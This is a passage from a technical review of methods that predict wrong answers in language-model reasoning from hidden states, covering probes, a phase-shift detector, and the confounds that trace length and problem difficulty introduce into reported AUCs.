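However, the results on the 500 test problems imply a far better detector. The method changes nothing until the detector raises an alarm, and it always takes the highest-scoring token, so a problem without an alarm should get the same answer as under ordinary generation. The detector raised no alarm on 190 problems (38 percent), and the model got about 120 of those right (63 percent). Ordinary generation solved 144 of the 500, so the detector raised false alarms on only about 24 of those 144, a false-positive rate of 17 percent. The rest of its 310 alarms, about 286, were on the 356 problems that the model would have got wrong, a recall of 80 percent.

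Recall figures of 80 percent and 27 percent for the same detector on the same benchmark are too far apart for sampling error to explain. Another of Gupta and Kumar's results fits poorly with the higher figure. They examined 50 problems that both ordinary generation and their method got wrong, and 28 of them (56 percent) had no alarm. The calculation above implies that about 25 percent would have none. A list of the 500 problems showing which had an alarm and which the unmodified model solved would resolve the discrepancy.

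The precision and recall in the layer sweep raise a similar doubt. At layer 8, precision is 0.52 and recall is 0.18. With 150 wrong and 50 correct traces, that means about 27 wrong and 25 correct traces were flagged, a false-positive rate of 0.5. If recall is only 0.18 at that rate, the left half of the curve of recall against false-positive rate can add at most 0.5 × 0.18 to the AUC, and the right half at most 0.5. The AUC could then not exceed 0.59, but the reported value is 0.678. Either precision and recall come from a different rule than the AUC, perhaps the alarm with its entropy condition, or one set of numbers is wrong.

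### Why the sweep does not show early detection

The lowest cosine in a trace is known only once the trace is complete, and it may come from the closing words, after the model has stated its answer. Its AUC therefore doesn't show whether an alarm would have come before the mistake, soon after it, or at the end.

Length makes the score harder still to interpret, since a longer trace has more chances to produce a very low value. Suppose that the cosines are independent draws from one distribution, the same for right and wrong reasoning, so that they contain no information about errors at all. Compare a wrong trace of m tokens with a correct trace of n tokens. The lowest of all m + n values is equally likely to be at any position, so it belongs to the wrong trace with probability m/(m + n). If wrong traces are r times as long as correct ones, this meaningless score has an AUC of

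r / (1 + r)

*U-Space* (2026) compared the lengths of wrong and correct traces on four benchmarks with three models. The median wrong trace was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median correct one. At those two extremes, length alone would give AUCs of 0.57 and 0.83. It would match the sweep's AUCs of 0.652 and 0.718 if wrong traces were 1.9 and 2.5 times as long as correct ones, respectively, and both ratios are well within the measured range.

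Althoubi found that the number of tokens in the output predicted wrong answers on MATH-500 with AUCs from 0.838 to 0.929 across eight model set-ups. Even the lowest of these is far above the result for the best layer in the sweep, which used the same benchmark. The comparison is indirect because Althoubi did not test Llama-3-8B.

Length alone can't explain the sweep, because all 32 layers share the same 200 traces and the AUC is near 0.5 at both ends of the network. Length would have raised the AUC at every layer if cosines behaved like independent draws everywhere, but they probably don't. Near the bottom of the network, a hidden state depends mostly on the token itself, so one common pair of very different tokens may set the minimum in nearly every trace, whatever its length. In the middle layers, the states vary more with context, so a longer trace has more chances to reach a lower minimum.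 The peak there could come from errors, length or both. Computing the AUC of length for the same 200 traces would show how much is left to explain.

Gupta and Kumar's one timing result is that rollbacks happened on average 53 percent of the way through a generation, with a median of 57 percent. They take this as a sign that errors form in the working phase of a solution. But alarms scattered at random would average about the same, 50 percent. Judging whether the alarms were early would require comparing their positions with those of the actual mistakes.

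### How to test an early alarm

The simplest way to remove the advantage of longer traces is to stop every trace at the same token and compute the score from what the model has written so far. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) reports results this way. Its uncertainty measures reached an AUC of up to 0.801 at token 300 on grade-school problems, and the AUC rose as the prefix grew. However, some short solutions will already contain the answer by token 300, so their scores do not show that an error can be detected before the answer appears.

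*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) uses only the first 48 tokens of each trace and drops any trace that has already given an answer. Earlier versions cut each text at the line reserved for the final answer, but on one set of logic questions, 56 percent of the usable answers had stated the correct conclusion before that line. The study also found that a short token limit can make correct reasoning look wrong. On a set of grade-school problems, 60.6 percent of answers counted as correct when the model could write 224 tokens. With 448 tokens, 94.2 percent of the answers that a program could read were correct. Many of the "errors" under the shorter limit were unfinished solutions.

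An AUC at a fixed prefix measures detection from a single check of each trace, but a monitor in use checks each trace repeatedly. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats the alarm as a stopping time, the first moment at which a running score crosses a threshold. A lower threshold brings earlier alarms but also more false ones. *Who Drifted* (2026), which monitors systems that grade language models, reports that repeating a standard test at every observation, without correcting for the repetition, raised a false alarm on 67 to 75 percent of streams in which nothing had changed. Calibrating the probabilities at each step doesn't solve the problem, because it does not determine how often a whole trace sets off a false alarm, as *E-valuator* (2025) points out.

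Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, therefore count a correct trace as a false alarm if the monitor flags it at any step. To set the threshold, they take n correct traces that played no part in building the monitor. If k of them set off an alarm, the threshold is acceptable as long as

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the false-alarm rate the user will tolerate. With 50 correct traces and a tolerance of 10 percent, at most four may set off an alarm. A tolerance of 1 percent needs at least 99 correct traces, none of them flagged. The rule keeps the average false-alarm rate within the limit, provided that future traces resemble those used to set the threshold.

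They tested monitors on Mistral-7B, which gets about 74 percent of MATH problems wrong, close to the share in Gupta and Kumar's sample. With the tolerated false-alarm rate near 30 percent, monitors based on a separate model trained to grade reasoning steps caught over 90 percent of the wrong solutions. Monitors based on the probabilities of Mistral's own tokens, which require almost no extra computation, caught about half. In Gupta and Kumar's confusion table, the phase-shift alarm caught 27 percent at a false-positive rate of 22 percent.

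Schirmer and colleagues also report detection delay, the average share of a trace that passes before a correct alarm. Delay has to be read alongside recall because it covers only the failures that the monitor catches. A monitor that immediately flags a few obvious failures and misses the rest will have a very short delay. In their comparison, some of the more complex monitors caught more wrong solutions, but much later. Delay also doesn't show whether the alarm came before the mistake, since an alarm halfway through a trace would precede a mistake at 60 percent but follow one at 10 percent. A test of early warning has to mark the first wrong step or the unrecoverable step and measure lead time relative to that step.

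Traces of the same problem are not independent evidence, so they should all go in either the training data or the test data. Kirin admits that an earlier paper broke this rule and reported inflated results. For the same reason, confidence intervals should be computed by resampling problems rather than traces, as Subhnil and colleagues do. These intervals can be wide. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports an AUC of 0.787 for a probe that reads only the first reasoning step, with a sample size of 89 and an interval from 0.634 to 0.840.

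Detection scores also need to be compared with those of simpler methods. Length is the obvious baseline, and signals that look quite different can still depend on it. Althoubi counted expressions of doubt such as "maybe" and "wait" in the output of one Qwen model and got an AUC of 0.807. Removing the part of this signal predictable from length lowered the AUC to 0.474. Ivanova and colleagues guard against this by building test sets with equal numbers of positive and negative examples in every 500-token range of length and nearly equal numbers for every prompt.

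A monitor can also score well just by recognising hard questions. In Kirin's larger set of logic questions, predictions from the hidden states of the first 48 tokens had an AUC of 0.683, compared with 0.681 for predictions from token probabilities combined with simple facts about the question, such as its length and the depth of the proof. Comparing a correct and a wrong answer to the same question controls for difficulty. Kirin's probe rated the correct answer as more likely to be right in 74 percent of 73 such pairs, with an interval from 64 to 83 percent, so it had picked up something about the attempt as well as the question. However, a text classifier that read the same 48 tokens did equally well, so the advantage of looking inside the model remained unproven.

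Much of this would take little work for the phase-shift detector. The cosine and entropy at each token of the existing generations are enough to compute AUCs at fixed prefixes, the rate of false alarms per trace and a comparison with length. Measuring lead time would require someone to mark the first wrong step in each failed solution. Comparing solutions to the same problem would require new traces, because a model that always picks the highest-scoring token produces only one solution per problem.

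## How early can a trained probe tell that the answer will be wrong?

Unlike the phase-shift detector, which applies one fixed rule to every trace, a probe learns its rule from examples, so it can detect signs of failure that no researcher thought to look for. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 report probes that predict a wrong answer after a few tokens of reasoning, or before the model has written anything. A trace that short contains no mistake yet, so the prediction must rest on something else, probably the difficulty of the question.

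### Training a correctness probe

Yuan, Su and colleagues describe a typical procedure in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They had a model solve 100 problems from MATH-500 once each, always taking the highest-scoring token, and labelled a trace 1 if its final answer was wrong and 0 if it was right. They then recorded the hidden state at the last token of each trace and rescaled every entry to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the traces. A linear probe turns this vector h into a probability:

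p(wrong | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The vector w holds one weight for each entry of h, b is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In an invented example with h = (2, −1), w = (0.8, 0.5) and b = −0.3, the weighted sum plus b is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8, so the probability of a wrong answer is σ(0.8) ≈ 0.69.

Training adjusts w and b to give the true labels the highest probability. But a hidden state has thousands of entries and the training set has only 100 traces, so some choice of weights would fit even random labels perfectly. Yuan and colleagues therefore add a penalty that grows with the squared length of w, which favours small weights.

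To choose the layer, they train a separate probe on each candidate and compare the AUCs using five-fold cross-validation. They divide the traces into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. When there are several attempts at each problem, they all have to go in the same part, or the probe can predict how an attempt will end from other attempts at the same problem in the training data. They then test some of the probes on 200 new problems.

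The meaning of a probe's score depends on the token position where the probe is applied. At the end of a trace, the score estimates whether an existing answer is wrong. Partway through, it predicts whether the eventual answer will be wrong. At the last token of the prompt, that prediction is based only on the question.

### Results on finished traces

Yuan and colleagues tested nine models. "Depth" is the position of the best layer as a share of the whole stack.

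| Model | Problems solved | Best layer | Depth | AUC, cross-validated | AUC, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 27 of 28 | 96% | 0.918 | 0.724 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53% | 27 of 36 | 75% | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 39% | 8 of 32 | 25% | 0.936 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 16 of 28 | 57% | 0.669 | 0.737 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76% | 12 of 28 | 43% | 0.884 | 0.852 |
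| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 16 of 32 | 50% | 0.703 | 0.811 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% | 39 of 48 | 81% | 0.762 | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53% | 32 of 64 | 50% | 0.956 | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33% | 64 of 80 | 80% | 0.977 | – |

The main reported AUC of 0.95 is for Qwen2.5-3B, the only model whose probe stayed above 0.9 on new problems. The other four probes tested on new problems scored between 0.724 and 0.852. On Qwen2.5-3B, the probe also beat methods that need less compute and methods that need more. The model's confidence rating on a scale of 1 to 5 had an AUC of 0.674, because it averaged 4.55 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for correct ones. Agreement among five sampled solutions had an AUC of 0.823.

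In one trace, the model was asked how much milk 52 cows give in a week at 5 litres a day each. It correctly found 260 litres a day but then multiplied by 30 instead of 7. The model rated its confidence 5 out of 5, while the probe put the probability of an error at 0.932. The probe gave this score after the model had written the answer, so the example doesn't show whether it can detect an error earlier.

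The best layer varied widely. Only three of the nine best layers that Yuan and colleagues report are 70 to 85 percent of the way through the model, where they write that the signal is concentrated. One is higher, four are between 43 and 57 percent, and Phi's is at 25 percent. The middle layers do seem a good choice for Llama models of this size. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and layers 14 and 16 were among the five best on all three datasets.

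Some of the highest AUCs may come from detecting traces that were cut off before reaching an answer. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model solved only 33 percent of the problems, while the 3-billion-parameter model from the same family solved 53 percent. Yuan and colleagues capped traces at 512 tokens in some experiments and 1,024 in others, and if the larger model writes longer solutions, it would hit the cap more often. A trace that hits the cap has no answer, so it counts as wrong, and its last token is quite unlike the closing answer of a finished trace. A probe could separate the two without any information about the reasoning. A probe trained on just 20 problems reached an AUC of 0.956 on Qwen2.5-3B, which also suggests that the difference was easy to detect. Computing the AUC only on traces that reached an answer would show whether the cap explains these results.

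The probes also did much worse outside mathematics. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, probes trained on the same kind of question and tested on new ones had AUCs of 0.54 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.69 for Qwen2.5-7B. Probes trained on MATH-500 had AUCs of 0.54 and 0.55 on ARC-Challenge, close to chance.

### After the first step

Yuan and colleagues scored 89 traces from Qwen2.5-3B using only the hidden state from the first reasoning step. The AUC was 0.787, with the wide interval noted earlier. They describe this as 98 percent of the performance on the full trace, which was an AUC of 0.800 on the same 89 traces. That full-trace result is about three standard errors below the 0.956 on 200 problems, so the 89 traces are probably a different mix from the 200. The first-step score is close to the full-trace score partly because the full-trace score is unusually low on these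 89 traces.

Yuan and colleagues also say that the signal is present before any error appears in the text, but nobody marked where the errors were. In *ProcessBench*, many first errors fall within the first few steps, so some of the 89 first steps may already have contained the mistake. The probe would have detected an existing mistake in those cases and predicted a later one in the rest.

The timing differed between models. In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap between the average scores of right and wrong traces was largest at step 1, at 0.41. In Qwen2.5-7B, the gap started at 0.11 and grew to 0.38 by the end. We would expect a growing gap from a probe that responds to errors as they accumulate, but the 7B probe was much less accurate overall than the 3B probe.

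### Probes that read even less

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained probes on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using 1,500 problems from MATH. The probes took as input the last layer's hidden states at the four most recent tokens. Their AUC was 0.84 after only four tokens of reasoning and stayed around 0.8 past the hundredth token. A baseline that combined the length of the prefix with the entropy of the next token never got above 0.59.

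Afzal and colleagues probed Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of the prompt, before it had written anything. Their test sets had equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. The probes correctly predicted whether the model's answer would be right for 60.0 percent of algebra questions from the AQuA dataset, 69.1 percent of Chinese school exercises and 76.4 percent of olympiad problems. When the probes had the finished solution, accuracy rose to 69.4 percent on AQuA but did not improve on the olympiad problems, where it was 75.9 percent.

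Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, also trained a probe on hidden states from the prompt alone. It reached an AUC of 0.84 with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, as high as David's after four tokens. When they raised the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, from low to high, its success rate rose from 86.6 to 92.0 percent. The AUC of the linear probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64, possibly because longer reasoning leaves more of the outcome to be decided after the prompt. But a small neural network trained on the same hidden states still reached 0.76 at high effort, so part of the fall was due to the limits of a linear probe.

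Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, predicted a different kind of failure, in which the model reaches its token limit before it finishes reasoning. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 200 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). In their first run, 43.5 percent of the traces reached the 10,000-token limit, and only 11.5 percent of those had a right answer, compared with 96.5 percent of the traces that ended on their own. Detecting the unfinished traces early would save a lot of computation. At token 50, a probe on layer 16 had an AUC of 0.615. At token 150, the best of all 28 layers was layer 20, with an AUC of 0.608.

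These AUCs are probably even closer to chance than they look. Oladri and colleagues replace any AUC below 0.5 with 1 minus that AUC, reasoning that a linear probe might have its labels reversed. But the training data fix a trained probe's direction, so the replacement makes scores that fell below 0.5 by chance look like skill. If they applied it separately to each test fold of 40 traces, a useless probe would average about 0.58. The probes did beat a baseline built from entropy, repetition and token count at eight of nine positions, by 0.035 on average, but a test across all nine gave p = 0.063.

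Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, obtained labels partway through a trace. Reasoning models often arrive at an answer, write "wait" or "alternatively", and try again. The researchers cut traces at such words, had another language model judge the answer in each piece, and trained probes on the last layer's hidden state at the end of the piece. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the AUC was 0.84 on MATH and 0.82 on GSM8K, but 0.67 on a set of logic questions. Probes transferred well between the two mathematics datasets, but a probe trained on MATH scored 0.63 on the logic questions.

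A probe that assesses an answer already in the trace comes closer to catching an error than one that forecasts from four tokens. Zhang and colleagues also used their probe to end reasoning early. Stopping the model as soon as the probe was at least 85 percent confident in an answer saved 24 percent of the tokens and lowered accuracy only slightly, from 88.6 to 88.2 percent.

They also tried to predict whether an answer would be correct before the model stated it. Accuracy peaked at 79 percent at the end of a piece and was 14 points lower a tenth of the way through. About 77 percent of this model's intermediate answers on MATH were correct, so always predicting "correct" would have been about as accurate as the probe at its best. Training gave extra weight to the rarer wrong answers, which lowers accuracy but makes the probe more useful for warning of errors, so AUC is the fairer measure.

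The table orders these results by how much of the trace the probe could use. The AUCs come from different models and problems, so they do not measure how the signal grows within a trace.

| Study | Model | Problems | Position | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K, MATH, AIME | before the first token | 0.84 |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | GSM8K, MATH, AIME | before the first token | 0.64 |
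| David | Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | token 4 | 0.84 |
| Kirin | Ouro-RLTT, 2.6B | logic, first set | token 48 | 0.758 |
| Oladri and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME (predicting endless traces) | token 50 | 0.615 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | MATH-500, 89 traces | first step | 0.787 |
| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | MATH | at an intermediate answer | 0.84 |
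| Yuan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | end of the trace | 0.737 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | MATH-500 | end of the trace | 0.956 |

### Can the text do as well?

A probe needs access to the model's internals, so to be worth using it should beat methods that use only the text. The usual baseline is TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives more weight to words that few other texts contain. Yuan and colleagues trained a TF-IDF classifier on the first reasoning step and got an AUC of 0.59, compared with 0.787 for the probe. They conclude that the model conceals what it has detected.

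The gap between the probe and the text classifier is uncertain. The paper reports the probe's 0.787 for 89 traces in one place, but elsewhere lists it beside the classifier's score under a sample size of 200. The two scores may therefore come from different sets of traces. If the classifier ran on the same 89 traces, its standard error would be about 0.06 and its confidence interval would overlap the probe's.

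Text classifiers that use more than word counts narrow the gap with probes. Afzal and colleagues compared their probes with a classifier built on BERT. Before the model generated its first token, the probes led on all six combinations of model and dataset, by 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points. Sampling error on such a difference is roughly two points, so the larger leads are unlikely to be due to chance, but the smallest could be. On AQuA with Mistral-7B, the lead disappeared later in the trace, and BERT was slightly ahead from 60 to 90 percent of the way through. BERT caught up because Mistral, when it went wrong, often wrote that the answer options must contain a mistake. Kirin fine-tuned DeBERTa, a stronger text classifier, on the first 48 tokens of each trace, and it scored 0.770, compared with 0.758 for the probe.

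Question length alone can predict success better than a linear probe. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that question length predicted the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B's success on mathematics problems with an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.68 for the probe. For the mathematics version of the same model, the probe's AUC was 0.84, well above those of length (0.61) and TF-IDF (0.64).

Ivanova and colleagues made a broader comparison, although none of their tasks concerns the correctness of an answer. The tasks included predicting whether a model was about to stop reasoning and detecting whether a hint in the prompt had swayed it. Averaged over seven tasks, TF-IDF, which uses weighted word counts, and a probe that pools hidden states from the whole text were both clearly better than chance on material unlike the training data. When the task was to spot answers that flattered the user and the subject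 changed from moral dilemmas to sarcasm, word counts performed best and the probes fell to chance. When the task was to spot the influence of a professor's hint, the performance of word counts dropped the most and the pooled probe did best. Probes therefore have no general advantage over word counts, and each new use needs its own comparison.

### An error or a hard question?

Text classifiers and probes can both succeed by recognising hard questions. Suppose a model attempts an easy problem and a hard one 100 times each, and gets 90 attempts right on the easy problem and 10 on the hard one. A predictor that gives every attempt at the hard problem the same high alarm score, and every attempt at the easy one the same low score, can't distinguish between attempts at the same problem. Pairing each of the 100 wrong attempts with each of the 100 correct ones gives 10,000 pairs. The predictor ranks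 8,100 of them correctly because the wrong attempt is at the hard problem and the correct one is at the easy problem. In another 1,800 pairs, both attempts are at the same problem, so their scores tie and each pair counts as half. The AUC is therefore (8,100 + 900) / 10,000 = 0.90.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes this as a formula:

AUC = λ · AUC_within + (1 − λ) · AUC_between

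Here λ is the share of pairs in which both traces answer the same problem. In the example, λ is 0.18, the AUC within problems is 0.5 and the AUC between problems is 0.988. Most of the studies above that score forecasts use one trace per problem, which makes λ zero. Their AUCs measure only how well the probe ranks traces from different problems, and differences in problem difficulty alone could produce any of the published values.

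In practice, a problem's difficulty alone can predict wrong answers well. Bulut predicted the outcome of each of 192,315 public DeepSeek-R1 traces from whether the other attempts at the same problem had succeeded. For 92 percent of the problems, there was only one other attempt. This predictor, which uses neither the trace nor the wording of the question, had an AUC of 0.873, higher than David's probe and Yuan and colleagues' first-step result.

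In David's data, problem difficulty could account for much of the probe's 0.84 AUC. Half of the 1,500 problems came from the two easiest levels of MATH and half from the two hardest, omitting the middle level. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1 percent of the easy half and 32.1 percent of the hard half. Flagging every problem in the hard half would catch 82 percent of the wrong traces and 27 percent of the correct ones, giving an AUC of 0.77. Within the halves, the probe's AUC after four tokens was 0.77 for easy problems and 0.72 for hard ones, but each half still mixes levels, topics and question types.

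The token limit may be a second confound. David's models could write at most 512 tokens, and 566 of the 1,500 traces used all 512 on reasoning, which left no room for a separate answer. If David counted those as wrong, the probe was partly predicting which reasoning would reach the limit. Bulut found that such a limit had a large effect on one group of problems, where the small model Ministral-3 solved none within 1,024 tokens and 79 percent within 8,192.

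The probe for endless reasoning does poorly on the same check. Each AIME exam has 15 problems in roughly increasing order of difficulty. In Oladri and colleagues' first run, the last five problems accounted for 41 of the 87 traces that never ended and 18 of the 113 that did. Flagging every trace from those five problems as endless gives an AUC of 0.66, which is better than the probe at any layer or position they tested. They argue that difficulty is not the main cause, because problem number explains less than 19 percent of the variation in whether a trace ends, but the hidden states they tested predict this less well than problem number does.

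### Comparing attempts at the same problem

Bulut held difficulty fixed by comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem. The probe was modelled on David's, and the public data contained 256 attempts by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at each of 128 MATH problems. After four tokens, the AUC across problems was 0.849, nearly the same as David's. Within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong attempts, the AUC was 0.496, with an interval from 0.466 to 0.527, and it stayed at chance at all ten positions up to token 512.

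This is strong evidence that the prediction from four tokens reflects the question. It is weaker evidence about later positions, because in Bulut's data even the AUC across problems fell to 0.586 by token 16, while David's stayed around 0.8 for a hundred tokens. The two studies used different models, problems and token limits. Bulut also used the last layer, as David did, so a middle layer might still contain information about the attempt. A separate analysis, fixed in advance, tested whether adding 15 internal signals from the first 512 tokens improved a forecast based on the question. The AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.85, but with 33 test traces the interval for the gain ran from −0.054 to +0.167, too wide to rule out a useful effect.

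Yuan and colleagues ran a within-problem comparison on finished traces. They sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and kept those with both right and wrong solutions, between 13 and 24 problems per model. They measured the gap between the probe's scores for right and wrong solutions with Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, d converts to an AUC of Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

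| Model | Problems with both outcomes | Cohen's d | Approximate AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14 | −0.30 | 0.42 |

The conversion is rough, and problems with mixed outcomes are the hardest to predict. Still, the drop from 0.95 to about 0.65 for Qwen2.5-3B suggests that the 0.95 mostly reflects which problem the model was solving. For the one reasoning model, the probe gave wrong traces slightly lower alarm scores than correct ones, but the difference was well within chance (p = 0.447). Yuan and colleagues did not repeat the comparison for the first step, so the 0.787 does not control for difficulty.

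A forecast of difficulty can still be useful. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to send each question to a suitable model, and matched the best model's accuracy on MATH at up to 70 percent lower cost. But a forecast of difficulty calls for a different response than a derailment does. Subhnil and colleagues use the term "capability gap" for a wrong trace that was already unrecoverable at the start. Going back a few steps can help only when the trace became unrecoverable partway through. For a capability gap, it makes sense to hand the question to a stronger model before generating any tokens.

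On at least some tasks, a probe can still detect something about the individual attempt when question difficulty is held constant. Given a right and a wrong attempt at the same logic question, Kirin's probe usually picked the right one. It did so in 76 percent of the 185 pairs where the wrong attempt went on to state its answer sooner, but in only 52 percent of the other 52 pairs. On grade-school mathematics, where right and wrong attempts stated their answers at nearly the same point, it picked the right one in 53 percent of 253 pairs.

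Bulut found a similar pattern by training a separate probe for each of the 22 problems. Three problems had a clear signal from the fourth token, with AUCs from 0.78 to 0.92. In two of them, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered with almost no reasoning. Both results suggest that the early signal within a problem often reflects the model answering too quickly. A monitor could use that signal to make the model reason for longer before its first wrong step, but the signal would not help it catch a careful solution that goes wrong at a single symbol, such as a plus sign.

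## Does the path of the hidden state show more than its position?

Every hidden state in a trace carries information about the question, so a probe that reads single states can do well just by recognising hard questions. Subtracting one hidden state from another cancels whatever they share, which might remove the topic and wording but keep the effect of the latest piece of reasoning. Several studies from 2026 therefore look for errors in how the hidden state changes.

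### Three kinds of movement

Write h(t, ℓ) for the hidden state at token t after layer ℓ. Papers use the word "trajectory" for three different sequences of such states. The first stays at one layer and moves from token to token:

h(t+1, ℓ) − h(t, ℓ)

The second also stays at one layer but moves from step to step. It averages the hidden states of the n tokens in reasoning step k and subtracts the average for the step before:

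s(k) − s(k−1), where s(k) = (1/n) Σ h(t, ℓ)

The third stays at one token and moves from layer to layer:

h(t, ℓ+1) − h(t, ℓ)

This last difference is what layer ℓ+1 added to the residual stream. A path through the layers has the same number of points for every token, while a path through tokens or steps gets longer as the model generates text.

A hidden state h points in the direction h/‖h‖, while its direction of movement is the difference between successive states divided by the length of that difference. A state can reverse the direction it points in while moving in a straight line, as in the sequence (1, 0), (−1, 0), (−3, 0). The first two states point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1, but both movements are (−2, 0). Gupta and Kumar's phase-shift score would be −1 for those two states, because their "velocity" compares the directions in which neighbouring states point. Measuring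 a change in the direction of movement requires three states and the cosine between the two successive movements.

The difference between two hidden states contains no information that the states themselves lack, and even a linear classifier given both states can compute the difference. A detector that uses the difference can still outperform one that reads a single state, because it draws on a second state and because subtraction removes shared content that a classifier might otherwise use as a shortcut. A fair test therefore compares this detector with a probe that reads the same states, preferably on new kinds of questions, where shortcuts tend to fail.

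### Longer traces have different paths

Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, measured how directly the hidden state travels from token to token:

directness = ‖h_T − h_0‖ / Σ ‖h_t − h_(t−1)‖

The directness of a hidden state's path is the distance between the path's ends divided by the path's length, so a straight path scores 1. If each of the T movements along the path were random and independent, the distance between the ends would grow with √T and the path length with T. A trace four times as long would then score half as high, even if its reasoning were equally good.

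One study compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions from the same families on programming, mathematics and logic problems. In programming, the reasoning models' paths looked much less direct on harder problems, with a median correlation of −0.73 between directness and difficulty. After the researchers subtracted the part of directness predicted by the logarithm of the trace length, the correlation became +0.41 for programming and only +0.05 for mathematics. The study concerns difficulty, not errors, but wrong traces also tend to be longer than correct ones, so any comparison of their paths needs the same correction.

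Length can also enter less visibly. Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning*, summarised token-to-token paths on 86 MATH-500 problems with seven features and used them to predict whether the answer would be correct. With only the first 20 percent of the tokens, the AUC was between 0.77 and 0.88 for three small Qwen models. The features include the first state, the last state and the average velocity, which over m tokens equals

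(h_m − h_1) / (m − 1)

Masoomi and colleagues describe this velocity as a linear function of the first and last states, but that holds only among traces of the same length. Across traces of different lengths, velocity and those two states together reveal m and, because m is a fifth of the full trace, how long the finished trace will be. A monitor could not know that length at that point. The features also include average position, so the AUC does not measure what movement contributes by itself.

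In *How Hard Does It Think?*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) measure how much the relations among a step's tokens change from layer to layer, and explicitly include the token count as another feature. The combined detector beat token count alone by more than 0.02 in F1 in only two of 18 combinations of model and dataset. One of its highest scores was 0.974, for Phi-4-mini on a set of multi-step factual questions. Flagging every trace would give the same score, because 95 percent of them were wrong.

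### Speed and acceleration between reasoning steps

Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, try to find the first wrong step. They average the last layer's hidden states over the tokens in each step. For the stronger of their two detectors, they then subtract the average of the correct steps in the same trace and divide by the spread of those steps.

Next, they project each step onto 16 directions chosen so that wrong steps stand out while correct steps vary little. These are the leading eigenvectors of

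(μ₁ − μ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ + C₁ − C₀

where μ₀ and C₀ are the mean and covariance of the correct steps, and μ₁ and C₁ are those of the wrong steps, with first errors counting most. If z_k is the projected position of step k, the measures of movement are:

- speed: ‖z_k − z_(k−1)‖
- acceleration: ‖z_k − 2z_(k−1) + z_(k−2)‖
- change of direction: the cosine between z_k − z_(k−1) and z_(k−1) − z_(k−2)

An invented path through (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 3) has speeds of 1, 1 and 3. At the last point, the acceleration is √10, or about 3.2, and the cosine is 0 because the path turns at a right angle. A small neural network combines these measures with the step's position and outputs the probability that the step is wrong.

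In their projected space, 84 percent of first wrong steps fell outside the usual range of correct steps, but only 41 percent of the steps after them did. This is a reason to watch the whole path. If an error makes the hidden state jump and then return, a probe that reads only the end of the trace could miss it.

The detector just described, the "teacher", cannot work as a monitor because it needs labels showing which steps are correct before it can subtract their average. Alvarez and Baheri therefore trained a "student" to imitate it from the unprocessed states. The student needs no labels at test time, but it reads the trace in both directions, which makes it a post-hoc monitor. The table gives AUCs for single steps. PRM800K and ProcessBench contain mathematics solutions, while the other two sets test factual accuracy.

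| Detector | ProcessBench | PRM800K | HaluEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.910 | 0.985 | 0.940 | 0.960 |
| Student | 0.750 | 0.998 | 0.884 | 0.965 |
| Linear probe | 0.678 | 0.913 | 0.786 | 0.900 |
| Teacher, dataset left out of training | 0.592 | 0.690 | 0.867 | 0.913 |
| Student, dataset left out of training | 0.625 | 0.513 | 0.583 | 0.514 |

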